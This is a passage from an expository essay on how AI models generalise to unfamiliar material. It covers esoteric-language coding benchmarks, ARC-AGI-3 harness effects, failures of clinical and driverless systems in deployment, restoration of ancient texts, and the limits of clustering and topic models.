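Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 in five setups, all of which included the full documentation of each language. In the first two, a model got the problem either without examples or with three solved examples in the same language. In the third, it had up to five rounds in which an interpreter ran its program and returned the output and any error messages. In the last two, further calls to a model planned the program or criticised it between rounds. Interpreter feedback helped most and produced the 11.2% in Befunge, which amounts to nine problems, all from the easiest group of twenty. No model solved any of the sixty harder problems in any obscure language.

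Sharma and Chopra allowed each response up to 32,000 tokens so that even wordy programs would fit. After the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, it is reasonable to ask whether this was enough, because many providers count a model's private reasoning towards such a limit. A model that reasoned for a long time could run out of space before finishing its program. But a shortage of space would not explain how the errors differed between languages. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge usually ran but often did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. For example, it often put visible characters into Whitespace programs, although the documentation rules them out.

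The most serious objection is that these languages are hard in themselves. Brainfuck reads one character at a time, so a program that adds 37 and 48 must first turn the characters "3" and "7" into the number 37. It must then turn the sum, 85, back into "8" and "5", which takes a form of division, and Brainfuck has no command for that. In Python, all of this takes one short line. Sharma and Chopra note that any algorithm can in principle be written in all of the languages, but that does not make the work equal. They acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, and consider this more important than their rarity.

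The table is also evidence against rarity as the main explanation. Whitespace has more labelled GitHub projects than Befunge, yet no model solved any problem in Whitespace. The best score in Shakespeare, the rarest language, was higher than in Whitespace or Unlambda. GitHub labels are only a rough guide to a model's training text, but if rarity were decisive, the scores would probably follow it more closely.

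A fairer test of unfamiliarity would use a language that is new but easy, such as one with Python's structure but different words. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study that did something close to this with Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, in which examples in the prompt raised a model's accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. It would also help to give programmers who had never used Befunge the same documentation and number of attempts.

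The low scores also reflect the fact that none of the five methods let a model write and run its own software. If allowed to, a model could have written a Python program that translates simple instructions into Brainfuck, as a sensible human programmer might. For many purposes this would be just as good as being able to think in Brainfuck, though it would not show that the model had that ability.

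### ARC-AGI-3

Puzzles that nobody has published avoid some of these problems. The best-known series began in 2019, when François Chollet introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the series, says the puzzles draw only on basic knowledge that children acquire very early. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles.

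Models now solve most of the puzzles in both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second in July 2026. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 contest, which ran on a very small computing budget, reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2. However, new puzzles in an old format may be partly familiar to a model. *ARC Prize 2025* warned that models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered a field, and that this created new forms of contamination.

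ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games. The player sees a screen and can act, but gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which rewards economy as well as success. For each level that a model completes, the score is

$$s=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

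where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is a human benchmark, initially the second-best result among ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions as the benchmark scores 25% for the level. If it completed every level with 26% more actions than the benchmark, it would score about 63% overall, and so would a model that played perfectly but completed only 63% of the levels, if all levels counted equally. (In fact, later levels count for more.) A score of 63% therefore does not mean that a model failed at 37% of the games.

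The scoring also explains some contradictory claims about how well people do. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%. Every game has been solved by at least one person, but most people did not solve every game quickly.

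When ARC-AGI-3 was released, The Decoder gave the best model score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation's revised paper of April raised the best score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores were still below 1% in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. They then rose very quickly, reaching 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also scored 99.9% on the same games that day.

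### What the harness contributes

The two Astra scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness sends the model each new screen, passes the model's moves to the game and determines what the model can retain from earlier turns. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that the model's developer built.

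OpenAI had explained in July why this might matter. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn from only a list of recent moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary (known as compaction), the model's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

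OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference with Astra. Its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning set to "none", Astra with the adapter scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

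The games were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. The Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. It can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because the models faced the same kind of minimal interface throughout. It may have held back earlier models too, but even tripling GPT-5.5's score would have brought it to little more than 1%. As TNW notes, many reports (including its own) compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixed up the effect of the harness with the difference between the models.

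*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports later scores, from December, that show the same pattern. The scores come from a single article on a small news site, so they need confirmation.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness can also contain a person's solution to the problem. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which someone had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. The software company Strands Agents says Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its general-purpose harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The comparison is fair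 only if both scores come from the same games.

### Practice on similar games

Targeted training may still account for much of the rise on the Standard harness. The games used for official scores are not public, but 25 practice games are, and a developer could produce thousands more in the same style and train a model on them. The official games would then still be unseen, but much closer to in-distribution.

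Opus 5 provides some evidence for this. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and Opus 5 scored about twenty times as much. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but The Decoder considers targeted data and training plausible explanations. Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzles based on the video game *The Witness*, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a less familiar mixture of the game's rules. If its general ability to learn new rules had improved twentyfold, it should have done better on these puzzles too. But one puzzle collection is limited evidence, and the two tests measure different skills.

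Astra's records show that it did more than repeat stored moves. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the objects and rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan several moves ahead. With the adapter, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though that median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened.

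None of this rules out that Astra practised on thousands of similar games, which could have helped it much as a changing stream of tasks helped Lake and Baroni's network. What the model learned would still be useful and would still count as generalisation to new games. But testing it on more games of the same kind cannot show how far that learning extends to other types of problem.

The foundation does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. A player can test a guess by making a move, and knows when a level is complete. Someone trying to work out what the merchants meant by "the green door" cannot test a guess this way or know when the task is complete. Faisal says the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea instead of discovering a hidden rule.

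## Failures of deployed systems

Reports from deployed systems cover shifts that nobody planned, whereas a test designer chooses what will be new in a test. They also cover mistakes with visible consequences in places such as hospitals and city streets, where a model's failure can leave patients untreated or ambulances stuck. But these reports are harder to learn from than benchmarks because nobody can rerun the same week without the shift, the company that owns the system often controls the records, and few people count the times the system worked.

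The best-studied cases come from medicine. Of the clinical models below, only the sepsis model was a product in routine use. The X-ray and schizophrenia models were research projects, and testing them on patients from other hospitals or trials simulates their first use at a new site.

### A sepsis warning system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

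The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own documents gave its model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, as Fierce Healthcare reported. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. It picked out a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 cases.

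Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's data, but part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had used billing codes, whereas the Michigan team required clinical signs and disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins. The two figures therefore partly measure success at different tasks, so not all of the difference between them is a failure to generalise.

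The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is a good sign of sepsis, but they learn little from a warning based on it. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. Relying on antibiotic orders is a shortcut that could work at every hospital and still be useless for an early warning.

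*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of this version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model detected only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, and that about half of its alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

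Epic released a redesigned second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

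| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version therefore held up at outside sites. The old one, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But a good AUC is not enough, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients and can't be used to decide where to set the alarm. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

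The study can't show which change produced the improvement, because every site used the new design, the new definition and local tuning together. It also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the alerts look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

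### Chest X-rays from new hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. A model trained on X-rays from two of the institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two and 0.815 on X-rays from the third.

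They also tested the cause directly by changing how common pneumonia was in the training data from each hospital. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model's AUC rose at those two hospitals but not at the third. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the patients at one and 3% at the other have pneumonia. A model that gave every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score would have an AUC of about 0.74 without using any information about the lungs. This method could not distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it at a third hospital.

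The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied models that seemed to detect the disease accurately but failed at new hospitals (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version 2021). Developers had often taken images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis, and the models relied on these differences instead of signs of disease.

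DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can pass the usual safeguard, a test at a new hospital, and still rely on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. For example, if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model can use the patient's position at either one. A low score at a new site is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model uses the right features.

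Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the images themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that were each designed to detect one type of shortcut. If such a model could separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the collection contained that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This supports careful data collection as a remedy, though the method can rule out only the shortcuts that the researchers looked for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) provides free software for finding such problems before training.

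Performance can also vary within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, report a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on its first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same place. Collection of the second set began less than a month after the first and ended almost a year later. The two periods overlapped a good deal, so the passage of time may not fully explain the drop in AUC.

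### Response to schizophrenia treatment

Chekroud and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could predict well which patients an antipsychotic drug would help within the clinical trial that supplied their training data, but did no better than chance on patients from other trials.

One possible cause is that the models were given too many predictors. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) found that 384 patients were enough to train a model that worked on unseen data when it used 33 informative predictors, but even 1,414 were too few when the researchers added many uninformative ones. With enough irrelevant predictors, some will match the outcome in the training sample by chance, and the model can learn to rely on them, much like the nuisance features that Sanyal and colleagues studied. Extra predictors often raise the score on the training sample, so researchers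 who judge a model by that score will tend to add more.

Other models have held up on different patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) used one group of 594 people with established schizophrenia and another of 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. Predicted and actual symptom severity after three months correlated at 0.4 to 0.68 within the groups, and at 0.4 to 0.5 when researchers tested each group's models on the other group. Models that predicted remission had a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% within the groups and 64% to 66% across them, where guessing would score 50%. These models generalised well but were not very accurate in either group, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in severity between patients.

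Neither result shows how often psychiatric models generalise. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, note that researchers rarely test such models outside the setting where they developed them.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

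Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these workers advise the car but do not take control of it. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

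According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A backlog of this kind can build up quickly. In a hypothetical example, remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and cars send 50. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait five minutes for an answer. If the cars sent 39 requests a minute instead, workers could answer nearly all of them promptly.

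According to the filing, the 829 cars that entered the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during which they could not proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January hearing at which Waymo kept the figure confidential.

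These figures give only an upper limit on the failure rate because, as Waymo points out, the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary traffic. If all of them had been at dark lights, with no more than one per crossing, about 23% of crossings would have involved a long wait. The true share is lower, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

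City officials described the consequences at that hearing. According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's light rail and the regional rail system, which have human staff, also cut back their services.

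Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. By Waymo's account, the driving software usually recognised dark traffic lights and applied the right rule. The requirement to ask for confirmation was a procedure from the company's early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. Waymo also lacked capacity, with about 70 remote workers and an overloaded hotline.

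The software still played some part, because a car that could judge every dark junction with confidence would not have needed remote help. But dark lights were not a new kind of input for these cars, whereas it was unusual for so many cars to need help at the same time. A test that sent one car through 7,000 dark junctions, with a remote worker always available, would not have revealed the problem.

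Other failures lie in the driving software. In May 2026, regulators announced a recall of 3,791 Waymo cars, which in practice meant a software update. The cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping, and an empty car had entered a flooded road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A second recall followed at least 13 incidents in which cars entered closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that in some of these incidents, the cars drove past signs that the ramp was closed.

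In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and had again entered closed freeway lanes. More remote workers would not have solved these problems if the cars drove on without asking for help. Without a count of the floods, closures and police officers that the cars handled correctly, the recalls do not show how common such errors are.

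### Monitoring and local validation

Operators can look for trouble by checking a model's inputs, comparing its answers with later outcomes, or testing it on their own cases before use. The arrival of COVID-19 shows how these checks differ. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first case and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses had said there were too many.

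Input monitoring compares the patients a model is scoring now with those it scored before. Here it would have shown a clear change, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But it would not have shown whether the model's answers had become worse, because one cannot tell from inputs alone whether the right answers have changed.

The number of alerts narrows down the explanation, though it doesn't settle the question either. If the only change had been the absence of 3,525 patients without alerts, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have given an alert rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, new kinds of patient or a change in how the model scored them.

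Outcome monitoring checks how many of the flagged patients had sepsis, so it could have shown whether the extra alerts were correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the model got worse or there was more severe illness to detect. Outcome monitoring is slower than counting alerts, and it depends on a definition of sepsis that hospitals and developers may dispute. Even a correct alert may not be useful, because many hospital routines for sepsis assume a bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

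Local validation tests a model on a hospital's own patients, ideally before anyone relies on it. The Michigan study did this with stays from 2018 and 2019, although the model was already in use. A hospital that had tested the model first could have learned before the pandemic that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The hospital could not have foreseen the surge in alerts, because its records contained no COVID-19 patients. Local validation detects differences between hospitals, but detecting later changes requires continued monitoring.

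Waymo's response to the power cut relies mainly on input monitoring. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also tell cars about a regional outage, and the cars then don't need to ask for remote help at dark lights, according to a manager quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but if a car misjudges a dark junction during an outage, a remote worker may no longer have the chance to stop it.

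## How pattern recognition, clustering and translation cope with unfamiliar material

Most of the deployed systems described so far did pattern recognition, such as giving a patient a risk score. People often group this task with clustering and translation as work that suits machine learning. *The future*, an essay on machine learning for digital heritage, lists clustering and classifying records among the tasks for which even older methods had been useful. The usual explanation is that all three tasks reuse known regularities, while a new interpretation has to go beyond them. If so, models should do these tasks well on familiar material and worse where the regularities are missing. Ancient texts and little-documented languages are good tests of this, because the material is often unfamiliar but specialists can still judge many of the answers.

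### Pots, mounds and typologies

Bellat, Orellana Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applications in Archaeological Practices*, reviewed 135 articles from 1997 to 2022, which described 147 uses of machine learning. In 112 of these uses, a model sorted finds or images into categories, and in 29 it predicted a number. Both count as pattern recognition here. Only six uses were clustering.

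Of the 147 uses, 79 (54%) succeeded, 40 had mixed results and 15 failed. Another nine had serious problems of method, whatever their authors concluded, and four had no clear outcome. The true success rate is probably below 54%, because authors mostly judged their own results and journals tend to publish successes.

Results also differed between tasks. The most common task was finding walls, mounds and other structures in aerial or satellite images, and 59% of its results were mixed or unsuccessful. Bellat and colleagues thought the methods worked best on massive structures such as burial mounds. The review can't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar landscapes, because a low wall under trees is hard to see even in a familiar one.

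A model that classifies pottery needs a list of types, and its developers count an error whenever its answer differs from a specialist's. If a dig turns up a type that is not on the list, a simple classifier will assign it to one that is. The list may also be wrong. Some archaeologists question the validity of certain typologies, whether a person or a computer applies them. A high score then shows only that the model's answers match the specialists', not that the people who made the pots recognised those types.

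### Restoring and dating ancient texts

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a network that fills gaps in Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when they were written. Its Latin successor, Aeneas, learned from more than 176,000 inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), Aeneas's 20 best suggestions included the missing text for 73% of gaps of up to ten characters. It identified the correct Roman province, out of 62, 72% of the time, and its dates were about 13 years away from the ranges historians had given.

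Google DeepMind also asked 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions to do the same tasks on 60 texts. Whalen reported in The Debrief that the historians' dates were off by about 31 years when they worked alone and about 14 years when they had help from Aeneas. With that help, they dated the texts about as accurately as Aeneas did alone. Jason Colavito, a sceptical writer whom Whalen quotes, pointed out that Google presents the results as useful starting points for research and does not claim they are definitive.

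These results are strong, but the material was familiar, because the 60 texts came from the test portion of the same database that supplied the training data. Tests on Greek also use familiar material. *Stoicheia* (2026) compares a newer model with Ithaca and Aeneas on inscriptions whose catalogue number ends in 3, which is close to a random sample. The new model's first guess was right for 74.5% of the samples, against 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for Aeneas. This is progress on in-distribution gaps, but it doesn't show how any of the three models would perform on a kind of text missing from the catalogue.

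### Medieval deeds from Bologna

In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) used 1,184 Latin documents that notaries in Bologna wrote between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries. The documents had never been public, so no existing model could have memorised them. The researchers hid pieces of undamaged text, so they knew the right answers, and matched the lengths of these gaps to real damage.

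They fine-tuned Aeneas on 80% of the documents. They gave the LLM DeepSeek V4 Pro a few worked examples and lists of words that often appeared next to the words around the gap, but did not fine-tune it. The table gives the share of gaps for which the first guess was exactly right.

| Part of the document | Aeneas, told the length of the gap | Aeneas, not told | DeepSeek, told the length |
|---|---|---|---|
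| Opening formulas | 68.4% | 37.9% | 24.4% |
| Main text | 50.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Closing formulas and witnesses | 52.7% | 27.1% | 33.7% |
| Notary's summary note | 40.9% | 19.5% | 14.8% |

A deed of 1132 shows the difference between formulaic and specific wording. It opens "In the name of the holy and indivisible Trinity", and anyone who has read a few such deeds could restore a word missing from that phrase. Later it describes land running from the foot of one mountain to a particular cross. If damage had removed the name of the cross, a reader could not restore it from the standard formulas.

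Aeneas's scores therefore fit the idea that it reuses regularities. DeepSeek, which was not trained on these deeds, did no better on the opening formulas than on the main text. This supports the same idea, since formulas help a model only if it has learned them.

The summary notes, which notaries made before writing out the full deed, were the hardest part for both models. One reason may be that Aeneas had few to learn from, since only 44 of the 120 test documents contained one and the training documents were probably similar. But DeepSeek was not fine-tuned on any part, so rarity in the fine-tuning data can't fully explain the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also found that 19.7% of the words in the notes occurred only once there, compared with 6.8% in the openings, partly because a smaller collection of text has a larger share of such words. The notes are probably hard both because they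 are rarer and because they fit many names and details into little space. They matter to historians because many record transactions for which the full deed is lost.

Aeneas was much more accurate when given the length of the gap. Its first guess was right 50.7% of the time with the length and 24.1% without it, or 29.1% and 6.1% for gaps of more than seven characters. DeepSeek's accuracy fell only from 26.4% to 23.9%. In Bologna, specialists could estimate the length of 93.2% of the gaps, but papyri are often broken along an edge, where the length of the missing text cannot be measured. *Apollo Restore* (2026) presents a model for Greek papyri that does not need the length of the gap, and claims the first AI-assisted restoration of a papyrus from Herculaneum, the Roman town buried by Vesuvius. Nobody has the original text of that papyrus, so the check that Zhang and colleagues relied on is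 not possible.

In a text with real damage, a guess can differ from the original and still be good Latin that makes sense. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a palaeographer, a specialist in old handwriting, examine errors in five documents. They concluded that restoration can't be fully automated but that the models could help specialists by proposing candidates.

### From the missing word to the meaning

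In the deed of 1132, a man called Rainerius gives land to the church of Saint Victor for the good of his own soul and the souls of his wife and parents. A historian might take that at face value, or might suspect that he was ending a dispute or buying the church's protection. Restoring the text perfectly would not settle the question, because every word is already legible and the choice depends on what else is known about Rainerius, the church and the habits of notaries.

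Aeneas's best-known result lies close to this boundary. It concerns the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Historians disagree about when it was composed, and Aeneas gave two likely periods, with a smaller peak around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Thea Sommerschield, who co-led the research, calls the way Aeneas modelled the debate exciting.

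The two peaks show that the text has features typical of both periods, but not why. Augustus could have written it early and revised it late, or written it in old age using the official phrases of his youth. A historian has to argue from other evidence to decide between these explanations.

Aeneas also found similarities between the *Res Gestae* and Roman legal documents, which according to the researchers no historian had noted before. This may well help with interpretation, since historians rely heavily on parallels in their arguments. But a parallel is a shared phrase or formula, and someone still has to decide whether Augustus borrowed legal language to make his power look lawful, or whether official texts of the time simply sounded like that.

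### Kleinberg's theorem

A clustering method starts with no categories, only some measure of the distance between items. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have three properties that all seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged, so it makes no difference whether one measures in inches or centimetres.
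- Richness: for every possible way of dividing up the items, there are some distances for which the method produces it.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart.

Three letters, A, B and C, can illustrate the conflict. Richness requires that some set of distances makes the method put all three in one group, and consistency requires the same grouping if every distance shrinks to the same very small number, say 0.1. Richness also requires that some other set of distances makes the method keep all three apart, and consistency requires the same separation if every distance grows to the same large number, say 10. But multiplying distances of 0.1 by 100 turns the first case into the second, so scale invariance requires the same groups in both. No method can therefore satisfy all three requirements, and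 the argument works for any set of two or more items.

Every practical method therefore fails to meet at least one requirement. A rule that joins letters less than 5 units apart depends on the unit. A rule that always makes four groups cannot produce any other number. A third rule, which joins letters whose distance is at most half the largest distance in the collection, breaks consistency. An example adapted from *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, an online explanation, shows how. If all three letters are 1 apart, the cut-off is 0.5 and each letter forms its own group. If A and B then move to 2 apart while C stays 1 from each, the cut-off rises to 1 and C joins both of them. All three letters are now in one group, although no two of them moved closer together.

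Consistency is the least convincing of the theorem's three requirements, since moving six groups into three tight pairs might be a good reason to see three groups. Theorists have since found modified requirements that some standard methods satisfy, in some cases only when the data fall into clear groups. The data alone still do not determine the right groups, because somebody has to choose which requirement to give up.

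The theorem also takes the distances as given, although choosing them is often the larger decision. Grouping letters by vocabulary may separate them by subject, while grouping them by handwriting will separate them by writer. Google DeepMind found that Aeneas's internal representations grouped inscriptions by date much more clearly than those of general-purpose language models did. This is to be expected because Aeneas had learned to predict dates, and it doesn't make its groups better for someone studying religion.

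Clustering does not visibly fail on unfamiliar material. A clustering method will usually put an unfamiliar document in a group with others or in a group of its own, and there are no correct labels to check either choice against.

### Topic models and their readers

Topic models are a common way to cluster text. They identify sets of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and describe each document as a mixture of topics. The usual technical test measured how well a model predicted the words in documents left out of its training.

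*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether topic models that were good at predicting unseen documents also produced topics that made sense to people. Readers saw the most typical words of a topic with one word from elsewhere mixed in, and had to find the intruder. This is easy with "harbour, cargo, ship, captain, sail, sonnet" (an invented example), but if a topic has no clear theme, readers can only guess. In a second task, readers saw part of a document with several topics and had to pick the topic that did not belong. Models that predicted unseen documents better did not have topics that readers found more coherent, and sometimes had less coherent ones. The prediction score was an ordinary in-distribution test, and even on familiar material it was a poor guide to whether the topics were useful.

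LLMs can now read documents and write a title for each topic, which makes the results much easier to read. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) measured what people learned about a collection with different tools. LLM-based methods did better on average than older topic models, but on specialised collections their topics were often too general to teach users much. Human supervision reduced this problem but required more work. One would expect roughly this problem with unfamiliar material, since a model that knows little about a field can still produce a label broad enough to be hard to call wrong.

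Clustering most clearly becomes interpretation when someone names a group. Suppose a method groups village court records in which the words "horse", "night", "fence" and "neighbour" are common. A historian could call the group "theft" or "quarrels over land". Both names fit the words, but each is a different claim about the village, and anyone who later counts the "theft" cases will be relying on the historian's choice.

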